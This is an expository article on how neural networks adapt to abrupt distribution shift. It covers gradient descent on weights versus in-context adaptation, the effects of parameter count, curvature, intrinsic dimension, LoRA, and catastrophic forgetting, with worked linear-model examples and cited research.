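# Adapting neural networks to abrupt distribution shift: slow weight updates and fast adaptation through context

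## Distribution shift and the two ways a network can respond

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by running it through a large set of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs agree with a collection of examples that have known answers. The network then works best on data that resemble those examples. Distribution shift is a change in the statistics of the data a network receives. After such a change, performance usually falls and stays low until the network adjusts. Networks that adjust by further training tend to need many examples. Animals often need only a couple of trials, even for a completely new rule, according to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025).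 Some networks come closer to that speed by inferring the new situation from recent evidence while their weights stay fixed. A common explanation for the difference in speed is that further training has a great many weights to change, while identifying a new situation takes little information.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network is a function f(x, θ) of an input x and the weights θ, a long list of numbers. Holding θ fixed gives a function from inputs to outputs, a view that Miani (2026) uses in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*. Each setting of the weights therefore picks one function from a large family, and training is a search through that family.

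The search needs a score. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the right answers; a typical choice is the squared difference between the two. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that weight increases slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

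θ(new) = θ(old) − λ × gradient

Here λ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning* that the step reliably lowers the loss only while λ is small; a large λ can overshoot the target repeatedly. In practice, each step uses a few random examples instead of the whole collection (stochastic gradient descent), which reduces the computation per step but makes the steps somewhat noisy.

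A network with a single weight w, which outputs w times x, can show what happens after a shift. Suppose the right answer has always been 2x and training has brought w to 2. Then, from one example to the next, the right answer changes to −2x. With squared error, inputs of x = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the distance between w and its new target, so w needs 17 examples to come within 0.1 of −2. A learning rate of 0.5 would cover the whole distance in one step when x = 1, but when x = 2 it overshoots so far that the distance triples.

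### What can shift

The data distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input x and correct output y. It factors as p(x) times p(y | x), or as p(y) times p(x | y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) follows the usual practice of defining the kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays the same.

In an input shift (or covariate shift), p(x) changes while the correct output for any given input stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. It should still label pedestrians as pedestrians, but the pixels look different, and the network may never have learned the right function for them. The paper also lists, as another cause, software that assumes Celsius when the rest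 of the system assumes Fahrenheit, but this fits the definition less well because the number 30 then calls for a different response.

In a label shift, the frequencies p(y) change while p(x | y) stays fixed. For example, a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. This is the mildest case, because Bayes' theorem can correct the outputs without any change to the weights. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people gives a patient a 90% chance of being sick, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one person in a hundred is sick where the classifier is now used, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, to 1 in 11, and the corrected probability is about 8%. The correction requires only the new frequency. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes how to estimate it from the classifier's average outputs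 on unlabeled data and its known pattern of errors, provided the classifier was reasonably accurate before the shift and no new categories have appeared.

The last kind is a shift in the input-output relation p(y | x), which many authors call concept shift. In the textbook's everyday example, the same soft drink has different names across the United States. In its extreme example, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight. The pictures stay the same, so no number of unlabeled pictures could reveal the change. A network can adjust to this kind of shift only if it receives feedback, such as a correct answer, a reward or an instruction. If a task is one fixed relation between inputs and correct outputs, this kind of shift replaces one task with another, as in the move from 2x to −2x.

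Old data can then make predictions worse. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn derived the exact condition for this in a form of linear regression whose inputs vary equally in all directions. The condition depends on the coefficient vectors of the old and new relations, specifically the length of the new vector divided by that of the old, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. If the result is above one half, more examples of the old relation improve predictions under the new one, and if it is below one half, they make those predictions worse. For vectors of equal length, the threshold is an angle of 60 degrees. A change from 2x to −2x is a turn of 180 degrees, so more old data makes predictions worse.

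(The vocabulary is not uniform. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, apply "concept drift" to any change in p(x, y), where Nguyen and colleagues keep "concept shift" for the relation alone.)

Real distribution shifts tend to combine more than one kind of change. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used model, made by Epic Systems, that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the patient population, and with it the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the model was raising spurious alerts. The model did not adjust to the change, and a committee chaired by one of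 these researchers decided to switch it off. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives dataset shift only as a possible explanation for the increase in alerts, and adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources.

### Abrupt and gradual, old and new

Khan and Sadaoui measure the speed of a transition by the number of examples that pass before the new situation is in place. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) defines an abrupt shift as a transition of exactly one step, from one example to the next, and distinguishes two slower patterns. In gradual drift, each example during the transition comes from either the old source or the new one, and Khan and Sadaoui add that the new one becomes more and more common. In incremental drift, the parameters of a single source change by small amounts, as when a camera lens slowly wears.

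Gradient descent copes well when the data distribution shifts slowly. The textbook chapter recommends starting from the existing weights and taking a few update steps on new data, and it describes extreme sudden shifts as rare in practice. Whether slow adaptation matters depends on how long the new conditions last. A network that needs 1,000 examples to adjust loses little if a task lasts for a million examples, but it never catches up if tasks arrive in blocks of 500 consecutive examples.

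A shift can also bring back an earlier task, as when shopping habits change every December and change back in January. The network may then already contain what it needs and only have to retrieve it, whereas a new task requires it to learn something. Durstewitz and colleagues suspect that animals use different neural mechanisms for the two cases, and note that the environment does not always make clear which case holds. The one-weight network can face the same ambiguity. After a shift, the pair x = 1, y = −2 fits both the familiar task −2x and an entirely new task, x − 3.

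### Changing the weights or changing the activity

Durstewitz and colleagues distinguish two basic ways a system can deal with a new situation. It can adapt its parameters ("in-weights" learning), or it can infer the right response online from what it observes ("in-context" learning). A weight update is a lasting change that affects how the network processes every later input. Activity consists of the temporary values a network computes while processing an input, and it can change from moment to moment while the weights stay fixed. Context steers this activity, and it can be recent evidence, instructions, or a signal that indicates the task.

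A language model, for example, can translate a new English word into French after being given a few English words with their French translations. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) stresses that the whole adjustment takes place within a single pass through the network.

The one-weight network can do the same if it also receives the previous example, an input x′ and its right answer y′. Suppose it outputs 2x when x′ and y′ have the same sign, and −2x when their signs differ. After the switch from 2x to −2x, it makes one error and needs only one corrected example to be right from then on, whereas gradient descent needed 17. The network is now f(x, c, θ), where c is the context. A weight update selects a different function, while a change of context gives the same function a different argument.

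If the right answer becomes 3x, this network will output 2x forever, because it was built for two tasks and cannot represent a third. In larger networks, earlier training, which is often long, puts the range of tasks into the weights, so fast adaptation after a shift depends on slow learning before it. Durstewitz and colleagues write that animals facing a rule change may use either response or a mixture, and that the balance may depend on the rules they have met before.

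### Fast in what sense

Fast adaptation can mean needing few examples, little computation, or little elapsed time. Here, adaptation speed means the number of examples after a shift until performance recovers, unless another unit is named. A method can easily be fast by one measure and slow by another, and the clearest evidence of this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

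A learner can take several gradient steps on each new piece of experience instead of one. *MATCHA* (2026) varied the number of steps and found that, within a reasonable range, taking more of them reduced the experience needed but lengthened total training time. Performance reached per hour was about the same throughout, though slightly better with fewer steps.

Parallel computing can reverse the ranking of algorithms when they are compared by elapsed time instead of by the number of examples they use. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), an algorithm called PPO often reached strong performance in less time than two algorithms that need less experience, because it gathered experience from 2,048 simulated environments at once. A hospital whose patients have just changed cannot speed up data collection this way, because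 its examples arrive only as fast as people fall ill. This is the main reason to count examples when studying abrupt shifts in the world.

How well a method compares with another can also depend on whether we count operations or measure running time. The algorithms in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) generally compared less favorably with plain sampling in running time than in operation count, largely because a small share of the operations ran in slow Python code and took up most of the time.

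Adaptation through context needs few examples but can take a lot of computation. A language model has to read its stored context again for every new token (a word or piece of a word) that it generates, and *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that this reading accounts for most of the cost when the context is very long. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compares keeping a whole conversation in context with a system that extracts the important facts once and stores them. Extraction became cheaper after 13 turns for a context of 30,000 tokens, and after 9 turns for 500,000. A weight update similarly takes most of its computation at the start and adds little to each later use.

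The tolerable delay depends on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a controller that takes 100 milliseconds per decision, which may be fast enough for rerouting network traffic every five seconds but is too slow for scheduling transmissions in under a millisecond.

### The argument from many parameters

The claim that networks adapt slowly because they have so many weights appears in compact form in Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, where it motivates a model in which a few gates select among sets of weights. Set out as premises, it runs:

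1. A network that adapts through its weights changes a large number of parameters.
2. Changing a large number of parameters takes many examples.
3. Changing them also overwrites what the network learned before (catastrophic forgetting).
4. A small context, a few numbers that represent the task in force, can change quickly and leave the weights alone, and so avoids both costs.

Premise 1 describes ordinary gradient descent well, since every weight with a nonzero gradient moves, but it does not describe all weight updates. Engineers often freeze most of a language model and train a small part, and Durstewitz and colleagues list several ways to do so. Adapting through weights therefore does not require changing many of them, and an experiment can separate the two factors.

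The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Sandbrink and colleagues attribute the need for data to "high dimensionality", meaning the number of parameters. Durstewitz and colleagues also describe gradient descent as slow, with up to billions of repetitions and training samples, but that figure is for training a model to convergence and is little guide to how many updates a trained model needs after a shift. Learning can also be slow with few parameters. The one-weight network took 17 examples purely because of its learning rate. The gates of Sandbrink and colleagues are few and also learn on a faster timescale than the weights, so their speed could come from either property.

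The harm in premise 3 occurs only if the old task returns, in which case Durstewitz and colleagues call overwriting it "fatal."

The word "small" in premise 4 is doubtful. A handful of gates is small, but a language model's context can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and still change the model's behavior without any weight update. If the model adapts quickly through a context that large, small size cannot be the reason. A more likely reason is that the weights already hold many possible tasks and the evidence only has to identify one of them. The argument would then be sound for tasks the network has met before in some form, but would remain unsettled for other tasks.

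## Why changing many weights takes many examples

The second premise of the argument from many parameters is that changing many weights takes many examples. Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, argued that early deep reinforcement learning systems needed much more practice than human players of the same games because they updated their weights in small steps and had weak inductive bias.

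### Small steps and weak inductive bias

Gradient descent has to change the weights a little at a time because, according to Botvinick and colleagues, small steps help a network generalize and large ones cause catastrophic forgetting. After an abrupt shift, the weights may need to change a lot, which takes many small steps.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make a learner prefer some solutions before it has seen the data. A learner limited to a few hypotheses can identify the right one from little evidence, as long as the right one is among them. A generic neural network has a weak inductive bias. Its many weights let it fit a wide range of patterns, so it needs more data to identify the right one.

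Part of a trained model's error on new inputs, called bias, remains however many examples it is trained on, because its assumptions exclude the true relationship between inputs and answers. Another part, called variance, comes from which particular examples it was trained on. Noise in the answers adds error that no model can remove. Strong assumptions lower the variance but add bias if they are wrong, which is known as the bias-variance trade-off.

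Suppose a rule depends on 1,000 independent inputs, and after a shift the new rule is almost the exact reverse of the old one. Learner A assumes that the new rule is the old one times some number, and estimates only that number. Learner B assumes only that the rule is linear, and fits all 1,000 weights by least squares. Let the old rule's outputs have a variance of 1, the part of the new rule that A cannot represent have a variance of 0.1, and the noise in the answers have a variance of 0.1. A's squared error then drops to about 0.1 within a few dozen examples and stays there. B's squared error after n examples is 100/(n − 1001), a standard result for least squares with Gaussian inputs, so after 1,101 examples it is still ten times A's. Even though A's assumption is wrong, B becomes more accurate only after about 2,000 examples, and the new conditions may end before then.

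Botvinick and colleagues describe a remedy for each cause. Storing examples in memory avoids the need for small weight updates, and meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a network on many related tasks, gives it better assumptions. Both depend on slow earlier training.

### A rule that flips its sign

A linear model with d weights shows how the number of weights can affect the speed of learning. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get its output, w·x. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Training has brought w to the correct weights, v. Then, from one example to the next, the correct output changes from v·x to −v·x. With a single weight, this could be a change from 2x to −2x.

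Let e be the list of differences between the current weights and the new correct weights. Just after the shift, e = 2v. The squared weight error, |e|², is the sum of the squares of the entries of e. Because every input has variance 1, |e|² is also the model's average squared prediction error on new inputs.

On a single example x the prediction is off by e·x. If the loss is half the square of that, its gradient is (e·x)x, and a step with learning rate r gives

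e(new) = e − r (e·x) x

(This r is twice the λ of the one-weight network, whose loss did not have the factor of one half.) Taking squared lengths on both sides gives

|e(new)|² = |e|² − 2r (e·x)² + r² (e·x)² |x|²

The next step is to average over x. The number e·x is Gaussian with variance |e|², so the middle term averages −2r|e|². For the last term, note that a cloud of independent Gaussian inputs looks the same from every direction, so we can turn the axes until e lies along the first one. The average then becomes |e|² times the average of x₁²(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²). The average of x₁⁴ is 3, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, which makes d + 2 in total. So on average

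|e(new)|² = (1 − 2r + r²(d + 2)) |e|²

Werfel, Xie and Seung derived this factor in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* and split it into two parts. The first, 1 − 2r + 3r², comes from each weight's response to its own error, which they call gradient signal. The second, r²(d − 1), comes from the errors of all the other weights, which they call gradient noise. The noise arises because each example provides only the total error, not which weights caused it, so gradient descent spreads the correction over all the weights in proportion to their inputs. With 1,000 weights, a typical step is about 32 times as long as the part of it that points toward the new rule.

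The factor is below 1, so that the error shrinks, only if r is less than 2/(d + 2). For 1,000 weights, this limit is about 0.002. At r = 0.01, which sounds modest, each example raises the squared error by 8% on average. The best choice is r = 1/(d + 2), halfway to the limit, and the factor is then

1 − 1/(d + 2)

When d = 1000, each example removes only about a thousandth of the remaining squared error, even at the best learning rate, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 4,600 examples. Right after the flip, the old rule does worse than always outputting zero, so the model needs about 1,400 of those examples just to do equally well.

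If we freeze the old weights v and multiply their output by a single adjustable number s, the model outputs s(v·x), and s has to move from 1 to −1. With v scaled so that v·x has variance 1, this is the same problem with d = 1. Each example can at best multiply the expected error by two thirds, so a hundredfold reduction takes 12 examples. A learner that also knew that s must be 1 or −1 would need only one example, because comparing the sign of the correct answer with the sign of v·x would determine s.

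The gap between 4,600 and 12 examples is due partly to gradient descent and partly to the number of unknowns. Each example supplies one linear equation, so 1,000 examples determine 1,000 weights exactly. A learner that changes the weights as little as possible while satisfying every equation so far removes, on average, a thousandth of the initial squared error with each example, so it reaches the hundredfold reduction after 990 examples.

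| Learner | What it takes for granted | Examples for a hundredfold reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent on all weights, each example used once | the rule is linear | about 4,600 |
| Exact solution for all weights | the rule is linear | 990 |
| Gradient descent on one multiplier | the new rule is a multiple of the old one | 12 |
| Choice between two rules | the new rule is the old one or its reverse | 1 |

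Gradient descent wastes a factor of between four and five. The rest of the gap comes from what the learner takes for granted.

### Gradient noise and batches

In this problem, d affects how many examples the model needs, but not how many steps if each step uses the exact average gradient over all possible inputs. Each such step multiplies e by 1 − r, whether the model has ten weights or ten million. At r = 0.9, one step cuts the squared error a hundredfold.

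Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) analyzed the cases between these extremes in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*. If each step averages the gradient over a batch of m fresh examples, it can at best multiply the squared error by 1 − m/(m + d + 1). With 1,000 weights and batches of 1,001, each step halves the squared error, so seven steps are enough for the hundredfold reduction. But those seven steps use about 7,000 examples, while single-example steps need only 4,600. In this setting, larger batches therefore don't help a hospital that has to wait for patients. A company with a large stock of data on the new situation could use them to adjust in a few steps.

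The small learning rate in the one-example case thus protects against noise. Sandbrink and colleagues note that their gates no longer need a faster timescale than the weights when the task has enough dimensions. The sign-flip example suggests that this is because the gradient on a shared multiplier grows with the number of weights it scales. If s and the weights learn together with the same small learning rate, and each old weight is about 1 in size, the gradient on s sums contributions from all 1,000 weights and is about 1,000 times as large as the gradient on any single weight.

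### Curvature

The example also assumed that every input varies equally. Werfel and colleagues call this a worst case of sorts, and real data are far from it. The number of examples needed depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. In a linear model, the curvature in a direction is the variance of the input in that direction.

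A model with two weights can learn slowly if its inputs are uncorrelated and the first has a variance of 1 while the second has a variance of 0.01. Even with the exact average gradient, the learning rate cannot exceed 2 divided by the largest curvature, a limit that *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) states for any quadratic loss and that equals 2 here. With a learning rate of 1, the first weight reaches its target in one step, but the error in the second shrinks by only 1% per step, so its squared error takes about 230 steps to fall a hundredfold. A thousand weights whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance can all reach their targets in one step. The slow weight usually matters little, because an input that hardly varies hardly affects the predictions, but if the shift changed only that weight's target, all of the new error shrinks at the slow rate.

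When curvature is uneven, the number of weights can have almost no effect on learning speed. Bordelon and Pehlevan studied curvatures that fall off as a power law, as they tend to for natural images and audio. The loss then also falls as a power of the number of examples, at a rate that depends on how quickly the curvatures fall off and how the rule being learned lines up with them. In their necessary condition for learning to converge, the sum of the squared curvatures takes the place of d, the number of weights. If all curvatures are 1, the sum is d, but if they are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, it stays below 1.09 however many weights there are.

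They checked the theory on image datasets and found that models learned real images much faster than random inputs without such structure. They also trained networks of different depths, all 500 units wide, on handwritten digits. The deeper networks, which have more weights, learned faster because their curvatures fall off more slowly. The theory matches these results for wide networks that behave almost linearly during training, but it does not cover networks whose internal features change a lot.

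In ordinary deep networks, the curvature of the loss changes during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the steepest curvature rises until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate. On a quadratic loss, training would diverge above that limit, but in these networks the curvature hovers near it and the loss keeps falling in the long run. When the researchers cut the learning rate, the curvature rose to the new, higher limit. The learning rate a network can tolerate after a shift therefore depends partly on the learning rate used before the shift.

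*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that with small batches, the curvature along the current batch's gradient settles near the limit, while the curvature of the loss over all the data stays below it. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) likewise treats stability as depending on how curvature is distributed across batches. The sign-flip model is a simple example. Its average loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, which would allow a learning rate of up to 2. But the loss on a single example has a curvature of |x|², or about d, along its gradient, which is why the limit is 2/(d + 2).

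### Intrinsic dimension

Many of a network's weights are redundant, but they need not slow learning. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) give a toy case in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. The weights can move in 990 directions without affecting the loss, so the problem's intrinsic dimension is 10. Gradient descent never moves in those 990 directions, and with a well-chosen learning rate it corrects every group's sum in one step. Groups of 1,000 weights would need a learning rate ten times smaller, but their sums would change just as fast.

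The intrinsic dimension of a real network can't be counted directly, so Li and colleagues measured it by experiment. They started from a network's random initial weights, chose a small number of random directions in the space of all weights, and let training change the weights only along those directions. Then they added directions until the network reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained one, and took the number of directions needed as the intrinsic dimension. A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions to classify handwritten digits at that level. Across 20 networks for the same task, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

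Earlier training lowers the intrinsic dimension further. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to language models that had already trained on large amounts of text and were then fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular task. RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, but training about 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of full performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers also trained a smaller version of the model from scratch. The intrinsic dimension of several tasks fell steadily as this general training went on, although the training never included those tasks. Across many existing models, the larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

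The 90% threshold is lenient. In the paper's illustration, if full training reaches 85% accuracy, then 76.5% is enough to count as matching it. On a yes-or-no task where guessing gets 50%, that is about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. But the finding that pre-training lowers intrinsic dimension does not depend on the exact threshold, and it supports the view that pre-training has already taught the model most of what a new task requires.

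Intrinsic dimension measures how many numbers a solution needs, not how fast training finds them. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) trained networks to solve a physics equation, restricting training to random subspaces. Ten directions were enough to match the full network's final loss, but training took longer than in the full network and was faster with more directions. Because the equation can supply unlimited training data, the result is about the number of training steps rather than the number of examples. It is still evidence against a simple rule that learning is faster with fewer free directions.

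### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, allows a more direct test, because it trains the same model on the same data with far fewer adjustable weights. It freezes each large matrix of weights W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to it:

W′ = W + BA

LoRA trains only the matrices A and B. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, sets the number of trainable weights. At rank 1, an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million of them. If examples had to determine each weight separately, LoRA would need thousands of times fewer examples than full fine-tuning.

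*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that training fewer weights did not speed up learning per example. It compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, searching for the best learning rate for each. LoRA and full fine-tuning learned equally fast per example as long as the added matrices had enough capacity for the information in the data. Low-rank versions kept pace at first but fell behind when they ran out of capacity, so training the fewest weights gave the slowest learning. In reinforcement learning on math problems, even rank 1 kept up with full fine-tuning.

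The report's explanation is that, at the start of fine-tuning, how much a model learns about one example from another depends on how closely their gradients align. If LoRA covers the layers that hold most of the weights, this alignment is about the same as in full fine-tuning. Models learned more slowly when LoRA covered only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, than when it covered only the other main layers, even when both versions had about 0.25 billion trainable weights.

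LoRA does not always match full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects results on both sides, including an average shortfall of about 2 points across more than 100 tasks on one older language model. It also warns that some earlier reports of equal performance used the same data to select a model and to score it. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no detectable difference between training all 300 million weights of a large vision model and training 0.26% as many, but its three runs per setting were too few to reveal a modest gap. These comparisons mostly concern final quality. Where LoRA does fall short, the cause is too few trainable weights, which does not support the idea that changing many weights is slow.

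Training very few weights can still involve many examples. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained only 13 numbers in a 7-billion-weight language model, which reached 91% on a set of school-level math problems. The size of the improvement is unclear, since the paper's text gives the starting accuracy as 76% and its results table gives 88.2%. Training went through all 7,500 problems three times, with four graded attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 attempts in total. The researchers did not test how little data would be enough, so 13 numbers may well need less. They suggest that training so few numbers worked because the model already had the necessary knowledge and only its style had to change, for example toward longer answers. The method worked much less well when the model learned from worked solutions, because it then had to absorb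 much more information, most of it irrelevant to the task.

### Large models that learn from few examples

Very large models can also learn from very little data. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) notes that fine-tuning can take orders of magnitude less data than training from scratch on the same task. The model has the same number of weights in both cases, but the weights start at different values. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model with more pre-training needs fewer examples of a new task. The main condition is that the part added for the new task gets simpler as pre-training increases. In the paper's experiments, larger models did work with shallower additions.

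Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on a single math problem to raise a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on a standard test from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached with about 1,200 problems (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*). *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen math problem can also improve answers in physics, chemistry and biology. The model still takes many learning steps, as it tries the problem again and again and receives a reward each time. The test measures skills that the model largely acquired in earlier training on mathematics, and improving those skills is very different from learning a new rule.

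Even with the number of weights fixed, a model's starting weights make some examples quicker to learn than others. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) measured how far a model's loss on a text falls after one gradient step on that text. This drop, together with how well the model already fitted the text, helped predict which texts the model would memorize during fine-tuning.

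The experiments that most closely resemble an abrupt shift come from research on causal models. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) considered a model with one set of weights for a cause and another for how the cause produces its effect. If a shift changes only the cause, only the first set has to change, so the paper argued that this model should adapt faster than one that splits the problem up the wrong way. In its experiments with two variables, the model did adapt faster. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) objected that this reasoning is incomplete, because mathematical guarantees on how many examples stochastic gradient descent needs typically do not include the number of weights.

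The sign-flip model's dependence on d is consistent with the objection. Guarantees of this kind usually depend on how far the weights have to move and how large the gradients can get. In the sign-flip model, each extra weight brings an extra input of the same variance, which makes the gradients larger and noisier. The extra weights slow learning because of this noise, so weights that added none would not slow it.

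*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) then compared updating the whole model with updating only the part that the shift had changed. With enough examples, the two gave nearly the same result, because gradient descent barely changed the unaffected parts. With few examples, updating only the changed part made adaptation faster. This requires knowing which part has changed, so the benefit again depends on a correct assumption about the shift.

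### How much each factor explains

In the sign-flip example, the number of free directions accounts for the increase from 12 examples to about 1,000, and gradient noise in one-pass training accounts for the further increase to 4,600. The figure of 1,000 holds only because every direction affects the outputs equally and the learner has no idea which of them will change. Neither condition holds in real networks. Most directions hardly matter, as measurements of intrinsic dimension show, and earlier training has often made the few that do matter easy to find. The premise should therefore be that adaptation takes many examples when they have to determine many things that earlier training left open. A network with a billion weights may have fewer such things left to determine than one with a thousand.

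Gradient noise is a smaller cause. It limits the learning rate, which increases the number of examples needed by a modest factor if they have to arrive one at a time. Uneven curvature can slow learning more, and there is no fixed limit on how much. For example, the two-weight model would take ten times as long to learn if the variance of its second input were ten times smaller.

Prior knowledge explains the most, so the fine-tuning results are weaker evidence about abrupt shifts than they first appear. Most of these experiments extend something the model can already partly do, so its starting weights already favor the right answers. After a reversal, the starting weights favor the wrong answers, and a network that has learned the old rule thoroughly starts further from the new one than an untrained network does. Its knowledge still helps if changing one variable can reverse the whole rule,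 but if training has to undo the rule weight by weight, that knowledge is an obstacle and training destroys it.

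## Forgetting, lost plasticity and the cost of abrupt change

Weight updates for a new task often overwrite what the network learned before, because the tasks share weights. The damage depends mainly on how much the tasks overlap in the weights they use, and much less on how many weights the network has.

### How an update for one task changes another

In a linear model, the output is w·x. Suppose a new example x′ arrives and the output for it is too low by δ. A step of gradient descent with learning rate r adds rδx′ to the weights, so the output for any other input x changes by

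rδ(x′·x)

An old answer stays the same only if x′·x is zero, for example when no entry is nonzero in both inputs. For small steps, the same formula holds in a deep network if we replace each input with the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. The formula also describes generalization, since the change improves the old answer if it needed the same correction and otherwise worsens it.

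Suppose a linear model has three weights, all zero at first. Task A has the input (1, 1, 0) and the correct output 1. Task B has the input (1, 0, 1) and the correct output −1. Training on A brings the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0). After a switch to B, training lowers the first and third weights by 0.75 each, to (−0.25, 0.5, −0.75). The model now gets B right, but its output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.25. If A returns, the model has to relearn three quarters of its original change in output, and doing so moves its output for B from −1 to −0.625.

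The weights (0, 1, −1) would have solved both tasks, so the model forgot because of the order of training, not because it lacked capacity. Alternating between examples from A and B leads to those weights. In this case, training in long blocks also leads to them, because each switch between tasks halves the error.

A reversal from v·x to −v·x is harsher, because no single set of weights fits both rules. Each switch back takes as many examples as the switch before it, however often the model has trained on both rules. A network can represent both rules only if its input also indicates which one applies.

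### The classic demonstrations

Researchers had long known that new learning disturbs old learning in networks with shared weights, but they underestimated how badly until Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed the extent of it in 1989. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts how they taught a network the 17 sums that involve adding one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it knew them thoroughly. They then taught it the 17 sums that involve adding two, which did not contradict the first set. Correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

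The other test in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) used pairs of words. People first learn that "locomotive" goes with "dishtowel", and then that it goes with "banana". After mastering the second list, people could still recall more than half of the first. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got a single answer on the second right, even though an extra input indicated which list applied. A task signal therefore doesn't prevent forgetting by itself if the tasks still share weights.

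A network that gives wrong answers may still retain some of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long networks took to relearn old material and found that they often recovered quickly, even when they seemed to have forgotten everything. French adds that later work found cases of more severe forgetting. In the three-weight model, relearning takes a quarter less time than the original learning, but after a reversal like the sign flip it takes longer.

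Animals can also lose earlier learning when conditions change. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They adjusted no faster to the return to 40 seconds than to the earlier change, so they showed no benefit from having learned it before. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* reports catastrophic interference in people under some conditions but not others.

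### Complementary learning systems

McClelland and colleagues proposed that mammals avoid the problem by having two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores single experiences, and the neocortex learns slowly as the hippocampus replays those experiences mixed with others. The theory accounts for why hippocampal damage can erase recent memories but spare older ones. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of learning a task performed at chance when tested later. Rats damaged later after learning did much better, apparently because the memory had by then reached the neocortex. In some severely affected people, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more.

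The argument for slow learning rests on a simulation. A network first learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly, and then had to learn that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When the researchers trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin with the old facts, it kept its old knowledge almost intact. It also learned about the penguin more slowly, because the old facts took up training time and because it learned less from each presentation of the penguin.

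Interleaving thus protects old knowledge but slows adaptation. McClelland and colleagues justify the slowness with a statistical argument. A network that learns the structure of its surroundings is estimating quantities, such as how often two features occur together, from a stream of random examples. A small learning rate in effect averages over many recent examples and gives an accurate estimate, while a learning rate of 1 keeps only the latest example. The argument depends on all the examples coming from the same unchanging source. After an abrupt shift, a small learning rate keeps the estimate out of date because the average still includes examples from the old source.

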